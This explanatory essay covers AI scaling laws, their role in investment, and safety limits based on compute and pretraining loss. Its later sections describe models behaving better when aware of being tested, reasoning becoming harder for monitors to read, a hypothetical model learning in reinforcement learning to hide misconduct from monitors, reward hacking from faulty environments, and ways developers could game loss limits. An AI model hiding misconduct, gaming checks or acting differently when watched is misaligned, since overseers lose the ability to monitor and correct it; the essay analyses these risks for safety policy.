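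A company that orders a gigawatt data center today can start using it in about two years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest models will by then be trained with 25 times as much compute as today's. The table compares that increase with how far researchers have successfully extrapolated scaling laws.

| What the researchers forecast | Increase in compute covered | Time for compute to grow that much |
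|---|---|---|
| Pass rate during reinforcement learning | 2 to 3 times | 5 to 8 months |
| Benchmark scores (Apple's direct law) | 6.7 times | 14 months |
| Loss (Delphi) | 300 times | 3.5 years |
| Loss (GPT-4) | 10,000 times | 5.7 years |

The last column assumes fivefold yearly growth throughout, which for reinforcement learning is only a guess. Even so, loss forecasts extend well beyond the opening of the data center, while forecasts of abilities, which are what customers pay for, do not. The loss forecasts also assume a fixed recipe, and the company will probably change its recipe several times before the building is ready. It will usually switch because the new recipe is better, so the actual loss will probably be lower than today's curve predicts.

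A data center is a less risky investment than a single training run because its owner can use it for something else. Sutskever says that AI companies intend to use much of the computing power they borrow money for to serve customers rather than train models. Figures from The Information, which Epoch AI uses in its breakdown of company spending, suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on answering users. About 40% of its compute spending therefore depended directly on demand. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. But scaling laws don't predict demand, so they help less to justify a data center that relies more on customers.

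Lenders now carry much of this risk. The Bank of England expects AI bond issuance by the largest cloud companies to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank warned that although the boom supports economic growth, the scale and breadth of its financing make the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that these companies could owe slightly more than $4 trillion. This is much more than their present debt because it also includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit.

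Bondholders receive only the agreed interest and repayment however well AI does, so they care more than shareholders do about how likely the bad outcomes are. A scaling law makes one bad outcome, the failure of an expensive training run, less likely. It doesn't reduce the risk of weak demand, and very fast progress could even hurt lenders. If new methods let a competitor match last year's model with a tenth of the compute, last year's chips may earn less than their owner borrowed to buy them.

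### Did the laws direct the field?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes faith in the predictive power of scaling laws as "largely responsible" for the explosion of AI investment in the 2020s. Statements by the people who made the early decisions partly support this. In a late-2024 interview quoted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the results that "at some point you have to just look at the scaling laws" and keep going. He compared finding them to discovering a new square in the periodic table.

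OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 four months later. Few outsiders were impressed at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that many scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. OpenAI's reason to go ahead, which its critics didn't share, was that its curves showed no sign of levelling off.

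The best evidence that scaling laws influenced companies is that an error in the laws carried over into their models. For two years, several companies followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and built models that were too large for their training text. Developers changed the proportions once DeepMind had corrected the advice. If companies had used the laws only to justify decisions they had already made, the error would hardly have affected their models. This shows that the laws determined how companies divided their compute between model size and training text, but it is weaker evidence that the laws determined how much compute they bought.

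Altman's own account supports the strong claim less well. He says that OpenAI started with a belief, held at a "religious level", that deep learning would keep improving with scale, and that the scaling results came later. Spending was also growing before 2020. Emergence Capital's *Adaptable AI for an Adapting World* (2026) says that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would mean a 33-fold increase by 2020. The figure comes from an investor in a company that promises cheaper AI, but OpenAI's own models show the same trend. By Bowman's figures, training GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much compute as training the first GPT in 2018, and GPT-2 came out a year before the scaling laws.

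The research was not new either. Gwern's bibliography of scaling papers includes several from 2015 to 2017. One of these, by Hestness and colleagues, gave Baidu good evidence of predictable returns three years before GPT-3, but OpenAI made the large bet. After 2020, the study of scaling spread quickly among researchers. Lourie and colleagues cite scaling laws for many other domains, and a survey by Li and colleagues covered 51 papers. However, researchers may have studied scaling because companies were already paying for it.

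Products provided another reason to invest. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how Google, whose AI research had relied heavily on reinforcement learning, scrambled to change direction after OpenAI turned the transformer into ChatGPT. Google had already trained PaLM with eight times GPT-3's compute before ChatGPT came out, so the change was less sudden than this suggests. A scaling law may have been enough to justify PaLM as research, but it took a competitor's popular product to make language models the company's priority. GPT-4 likewise helped bring OpenAI a multi-billion-dollar investment, according to Bowman, and by then investors could try the models themselves.

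Reasoning models are the clearest example of research that scaling laws did not direct. No pretraining curve predicted them, and Sutskever says that o1's reasoning was arguably "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". Since September 2024, the best Epoch AI capability score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. A company that had followed only the pretraining curve would have missed the most productive idea of those years.

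Scaling laws probably led a few companies to invest earlier and more heavily, and they certainly affected the shape of the models. From 2023 onwards, revenue and competition would have attracted large sums even if nobody had fitted a curve. The best test would be internal budget papers from OpenAI and Google for 2019 to 2022, which would show whether managers approved the large training runs because of a forecast.

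### Where the research compute goes

Companies spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, though one might expect the reverse if scaling laws made research predictable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the split for three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
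|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they listed their shares. To find the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu used

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

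where peak speed is in FLOP per second and utilisation is the fraction of it that the chips actually achieve. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation, takes 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $2.2 million. Utilisation and price could each be off by about a factor of two, so the shares are rough. MiniMax's also depends on one video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out its video models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that is too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind those models from the total.

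These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Besides experiments, the remaining 77% to 90% includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never release.

Most of the money goes on finding a recipe worth forecasting, and little goes on the forecasts themselves. If forecasts for OpenAI's final runs of 2024 took the same 0.1% of the runs' cost as they did for GPT-4, they would have cost about $500,000 out of $5 billion. A scaling law predicts how one recipe will perform only after someone has trained a series of models with it, so a company choosing among a hundred ideas still has to test them. Some of those tests must be large because the value of an idea can change with scale, which Epoch AI gives as one reason experiments take so much compute.

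Scaling laws were supposed to make experiments cheap, but Lourie and colleagues take these figures as evidence that they didn't. The cost of pretraining research grew exponentially, and experiments came to account for most of the cost of developing a model. They blame poor tuning of small models, which makes results from those models unreliable and pushes researchers to use larger ones. Spending may also have grown because scaling laws made experiments more reliable and therefore more useful, which would give companies good reason to run more of them, just as a cheaper medical test can raise total spending on testing. The share spent on experiments therefore can't measure how unpredictable research is.

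Spending of this size shows, though, that the companies don't believe they can calculate the best recipe and train only once. If outcomes were fully predictable, they could do that, and there would be little left to search for.

The split also matters to investors because a company that finances a search at the frontier may be partly paying for its competitors' research. Competitors can copy the results by reading papers, hearing rumours, or training on a leading model's answers. Such followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, however, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

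### Who can take part

Universities can't afford either the search or the final run. Marin, which began at Stanford, is among the most ambitious open efforts, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used nearly 400 times as much training compute as Marin's largest model. Both hardware and skill are scarce. Sara Hooker, a former research executive at the AI company Cohere, estimates that fewer than 5,000 people in the world know how to train frontier models at scale. In *Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), the write-up of a talk given that year, Hooker describes much of this knowledge as settings that one apprentice passes to another.

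This gap is in building the largest models, which is only part of AI research. Universities remain strong in highly cited work, according to the same write-up. Scaling laws could narrow the gap, since Lourie and colleagues learned useful things from models that train in under an hour on one chip. But an academic group that finds a promising idea this way still needs someone with far more compute to show that it works at scale.

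Hooker argues more broadly in the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that belief in scaling has marginalised universities, concentrated breakthroughs in wealthy regions and led companies to stop publishing. The last claim is easy to confirm. OpenAI withheld the size and training compute of GPT-4, and when Patel asked Sutskever how models might learn as efficiently as people, Sutskever said he had opinions but circumstances made them hard to discuss.

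It is harder to establish whether research has also become less varied. Sutskever says that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" until there were more companies than ideas. Epoch AI describes a possible mechanism, in which companies with larger training runs lose more when a risky idea fails and so tend to keep to proven recipes, while companies with less compute have more reason to gamble. These accounts are plausible and come from well-placed observers, but counts of papers or researchers by topic before and after 2020 would be much better evidence.

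Investors have begun to fund alternatives. According to Transformer, the start-ups AMI Labs and World Labs each raised about $1 billion for world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn by trial and error without human data. Together with three smaller companies, including Hooker's, they have raised about $3.4 billion, which Anthropic spends on compute in about a month. The alternatives may also depend on scale. The head of Odyssey, one of these start-ups, compares today's general world models to GPT-2, and Transformer adds that a leap like the one to GPT-3 would take far more data.

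### Hooker's case against size

Hooker argues that the link between compute and performance is uncertain and changing. Her best-known evidence is that small recent models beat much larger older ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, notes that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training on instructions, distillation and step-by-step reasoning.

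Comparing parameters exaggerates the effect, because the newer models learned from much more text. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the usual 6ND rule Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold reduction is still large, but it is compatible with a scaling law, which holds for one recipe at a time, so a better recipe can have a lower curve. Hooker's examples show that size is a poor way to compare models with different recipes, but not that enlarging a model with a good recipe has stopped improving it.

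In February 2026 Hooker made that second claim too. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, quotes her as saying that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". In her later talk, she conceded that frontier models remain large and that small ones are often trained using larger ones. She limited her prediction to the claim that the leading laboratories will not quadruple the size of their pretrained models again under the present architecture.

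Results from 2026 partly support her. Most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took relatively little training compute, so much of their improvement evidently came from better methods. But Cotra and Denain measured a sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is hard to reconcile with a saturated architecture. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model has a much lower pretraining loss and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Her prediction about a factor of four remains open because neither company publishes its model sizes.

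### Narayanan and Kapoor's warning

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people had misread scaling research. The laws predict perplexity, which hardly matters to users, who want new abilities. No law predicts that these will keep appearing. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautioned that a trend can stop without warning. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds both rose for decades and then levelled off, largely because going faster no longer made commercial sense. They wrote that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or that scaling might already be over.

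Their main point, that loss is a poor measure of usefulness, has held up well, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. The suggestion that scaling might be finished has not held up, because the largest training runs have kept growing, and Raschka takes OpenAI's published losses as confirmation that pretraining is still improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that larger models made little business sense because cost was limiting adoption more than ability was. Revenue has since risen along with capability scores, which suggests that ability was still limiting demand, although falling prices also helped. They were half right about synthetic data. They expected models to improve greatly by learning from their own successful attempts only in exceptional areas, possibly including code. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics became one of the main sources of progress, and these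 areas turned out to matter more commercially than those where they expected the method to help less.

Their boldest claim was that there is virtually no chance that scaling *alone* will lead to human-level AI. Nobody is testing this, because companies have combined larger training runs with new training methods. Even if they reach human-level AI soon, it won't show that scale alone would have been enough.

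### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever's remark carried more weight than the other criticisms because he had been one of the strongest believers in scaling. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. After the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

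He thinks today's models are missing the ability to generalise. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a talented classmate who practised for 100. He suspects companies make this worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

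Sutskever also argues that good ideas don't need the most compute. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at increasing scales, and asked how a small company with 50 ideas would recognise the one that mattered. Sutskever answered that his company has raised $3 billion and has no products to support, so more of its money can go to research than the totals suggest. But Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

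The rapid fall in pretraining loss a few months later is ambiguous evidence against Sutskever's newer view. Pachocki maintains that most methods in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training ever better predictors of text, which is close to the view Sutskever had abandoned. But the fall may have come largely from research, if OpenAI was working through a backlog of improvements, and that would roughly fit the description "research with big computers." Separating the effects of research and compute would require training the 2024 recipe with 2026 amounts of compute, and no company has published such a run.

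The complaint about generalisation is also unresolved. AI systems later solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, which is hard to attribute to memorised techniques. But companies train heavily on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress had not sped up by April on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, which companies had not targeted.

Sutskever and Hooker run companies that depend on investors believing something other than scale is needed, while Pachocki and Kaplan work for companies that depend on investors believing scaling still works. But the companies that spend the most on scaling are also hedging. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimates a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to look for new architectures.

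## Setting safety limits and checkpoints in advance

The forecasts that help a company plan its spending can also help it plan its safety work. It takes months to build a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or to protect a model's parameters properly against theft. A company that knows roughly what a model will be able to do can start on both before the model exists. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave this as a reason to forecast abilities as well as loss. Regulators can use forecasts in the same way if outsiders can check them. Compute and loss are the easiest quantities to forecast and check, so most proposals start from one of them.

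### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before the model exists. The developer must also test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

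California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows how much a run will use once the run is planned, and an inspector can check that figure against records of how many chips were used and for how long.

But a fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive every year as methods improve. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. By Ho's older estimate of threefold annual progress, results that took that much compute then take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP now. By Ho's newer guess of tenfold annual progress, they take 10²² FLOP.

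Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the American threshold, including some that were the most capable available. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the speed of its own research. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. Lowering it that far would offset about one year of progress at tenfold a year, or two years at threefold a year.

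Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it can change a model greatly while using little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer could pretrain a model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add the same proportion of reinforcement learning and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. The compute used later, when the model reasons at length for users, doesn't count toward that threshold.

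A compute threshold still works as a rough filter because it limits closer attention to a small number of developers. But a regulator can't use it to determine which of two models near the threshold is more dangerous.

### Triggers in company policies

The first company safety policies scheduled tests for dangerous abilities by effective compute, a measure meant to account for better methods as well as added computing power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published a few months later, required them after every doubling. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

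| Increase that triggers tests | Interval at 15-fold growth a year | Interval at 50-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 times | 8 months | 5.5 months |

To apply such a rule, a company has to measure its own effective compute, and Anthropic's policy suggested doing this by tracking quantities such as loss. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, so a trigger based on loss would not have fired between them. Anthropic's policy partly addressed this problem by also requiring tests every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining.

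The companies have since moved away from these triggers. OpenAI removed the doubling rule in April 2025 and now tests a model when it plans to release it, or when a new system or update brings a large gain in ability. Anthropic kept the fourfold rule in its 2024 revision but doubled the calendar interval to six months. Its February 2026 version relies on risk reports published every three to six months. Under the newer rules, a mistaken estimate of effective compute is less likely to cause a missed test, but the rules give less warning because most apply to models that already exist.

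### The proposal to limit loss

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down together, but the companies had no agreed measure of how fast they were progressing. In November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss as an advance signal for the whole industry.

Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The next limit would then apply. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, which is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide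 limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki does not give a level or start date for the first limit.

Proponents of using loss to set safety limits argue that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. Benchmarks become useless once models solve them, but loss has measured the same thing for years. A company can measure it before starting reinforcement learning and use it as a warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Its meaning also doesn't change as AI systems take over more of the research.

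Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains why it is urgent to set limits in advance. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself from 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring work could keep pace. He doesn't know which transformative abilities will appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but he expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

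### Four weaknesses that Pachocki names

Losses from different laboratories are hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own text, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. In an invented example, one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 nats, a total of 200. Another splits the same passage into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.65 nats, a total of 208. Only the second model is below a limit of 0.70 nats per token, although it predicts the passage worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage removes this distortion, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were easy. Laboratories would also need a shared set of test texts.

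Loss also has no direct link to tasks, so a limit at 0.70 makes sense only if you already believe that important abilities will appear near that level. And loss doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, so Ivanov estimates that capping it would at most halve the pace of progress. That estimate assumes the results for open-weight models carry over to the leading companies, which is far from certain. Companies would probably move researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training, which would make the slowdown smaller.

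The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. Near the floor, a small drop in loss may represent a very large improvement in the model. If the loss above the floor falls with effective compute as in the re-fitted Chinchilla law, going from 0.70 to 0.68 takes 1.8 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.50, 3.5 times with a floor of 0.60 and 18 times with a floor of 0.65. Developers who set a series of limits 0.02 apart could therefore be allowing either small or very large improvements between one limit and the next.

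Even with these faults, loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better pretraining methods as soon as a developer uses them in a large run. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### Kaplan's response

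Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss can rank models in the wrong order. For example, such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable despite its higher loss.

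Developers can also make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples: changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, replacing next-token prediction with another method, or leaving the format of the test text slightly different from the training data. None of these changes necessarily weakens the model after reinforcement learning. A company under a limit could make them without intending to cheat, because it has no reason to avoid choices that raise its loss. Customers pay for what a capability index measures, not for low loss, so a company that wanted a low index score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

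Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe, because developers would take smaller base models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning. They might also mix ordinary text prediction into that stage to get around the limit. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the reward of even one can teach a model to pursue a high score by bad means. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

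Anthropic also published misalignment scores for four models that went through the same post-training process. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The four models also had different base models and similar post-training, so the comparison suggests that a stronger base helps, but it doesn't test what happens when a developer gives a weak base much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic could test the objection directly by running that experiment on small models.

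However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts this risk but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds measures of the finished model's general capability, its ability to escape monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people still take part in that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on AI's share of research, how AI agents are overseen, and how compute is allocated. The company also plans to have outside evaluators work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.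 Amodei proposes waiting some days between finishing a new internal model and using it for capabilities research.

These measures cover more than loss does, but a company learns most of them later.

| Measure | When a developer can first know it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | When planning the run | Better methods, most gains from reinforcement learning |
| Pretraining loss | Before the run, by forecast from small models | Everything after pretraining |
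| Capability index | After post-training | Abilities without a benchmark |
| Ability to escape monitoring | After post-training | Tricks the testers didn't think of |
| AI's contribution to research | After researchers start using the model | Harm during the first weeks of use |

### Gaming and stored-up progress

The AI Futures Project considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies don't train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that this limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

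A company could easily game a safety limit based on loss with a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its average loss would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Auditors would have to read the training code and the data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. It would also sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming, for example if a company started training its models to predict several tokens at a time. Davidmanheim still thinks that loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

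Larsen and colleagues worry more about methods that companies discover but can't yet use. A limit on large models doesn't stop small experiments, so companies would keep finding better training methods. A rival could steal these, and a company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could catch up very quickly. Most ways of slowing AI down have a similar effect. For instance, companies that moved chips from capabilities research to safety research could later move them back. A limit on loss would leave somewhat less progress unused than a limit on overall ability, because post-training could continue. But post-training is also a danger, because Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that it alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then build smarter ones despite the limit.

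They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Progress stored up under the limit does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and developers could reduce that rush by lifting the limit gradually. Companies could amend a rule after noticing abuses, and could add limits on post-training to an existing agreement. Two of the weaknesses Pachocki names, the missing link to tasks and the unknown floor, don't worry them much, because these only make it hard to decide when to slow down, and they think the time is now. They would favour the agreement much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

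Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He prefers caps on compute for AI research, or delays before companies use new models. His objection also applies to Pachocki's milestones, because a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring might work well in tests and still fail on a model that recognises the tests.

### A hypothetical limit of 0.70

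Suppose the leading developers agree that no model may have a loss below 0.70 until they have a better way to monitor AI reasoning. They measure loss on a shared set of unpublished code, with a correction for tokenisers that leaves OpenAI's existing figures unchanged. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach the limit in about two and a half months.

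After that, a developer could still apply more reinforcement learning to its existing base models, let them reason for longer, make them cheaper to run and use them in its own research. If the best capability score normally rises 15 points a year, Ivanov's estimate suggests it would still rise by about 8 (range 5 to 11).

The developer could also test new pretraining methods on small models whose losses stayed well above 0.70. If, in a year, methods improved threefold and available compute grew fivefold, the developer could use 15 times the effective compute in its next large run after the limit ended. With a loss floor of 0.60, the loss would drop from 0.70 to about 0.66. That drop would pass through the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, with no model in between on which to test safeguards. Relaxing the limit in steps of 0.01 or 0.02 would avoid this but would require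 several more large runs.

An auditor would have to inspect at least the following:

1. The test text, to confirm that it is absent from the training data and that the company measures loss on it correctly.
2. A list of all large runs, checked against records of chip use, so that no model stays hidden.
3. The training objective, the tokeniser and the data, for choices that raise the loss without weakening the model.
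4. Saved copies of each model. The auditor could continue training one briefly with a falling learning rate, to see whether the loss would have dropped below 0.70 if the company had finished the run normally.
5. The post-training stage, for any large amount of ordinary text prediction.
6. The small runs and the fitted curve behind each planned model, with the predicted loss and its date.

Scaling laws help most with the last item, which would allow an auditor to object before a company spent the money. A developer whose forecast had an error of 1%, like those for two of Marin's runs, would have to aim for a loss of at least 0.707, while one with an error of 0.2%, like Delphi's, could aim for 0.7014. More accurate forecasts would therefore let a company go closer to the limit, which gives it a reason to improve them. But it would also have a reason to predict too high a loss for a run it wanted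 approved, so the auditor should compare its earlier predictions with the results.

Suppose a model with a loss of 0.72 learns during reinforcement learning to hide misconduct from its monitors. The company has still complied with the limit. If it had scheduled its strictest tests for a loss of 0.70, nobody would look for this ability yet, and a company that kept its base models at 0.71 might never run those tests. Kaplan's additional measures could catch the problem if the company applied them after every major round of post-training and before its researchers started using the model widely.

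Raising the minimum permitted loss to 0.74 at that point would prevent new models of this kind but wouldn't affect the existing one. The company would have to lock that model away or restrict its use, so it would need strong security and controls on internal access well before its models reached a loss of 0.70. A safety margin in loss can't substitute for these measures, because GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, and any limit strict enough to prevent o1 would also have prevented GPT-4o.

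If the dangerous abilities instead appeared only at 0.65, the limit would have delayed useful models for no immediate benefit. Developers could correct that mistake by raising the permitted capability level in small steps and testing at each one, but they could not as easily correct the mistake of letting someone copy a dangerous model.
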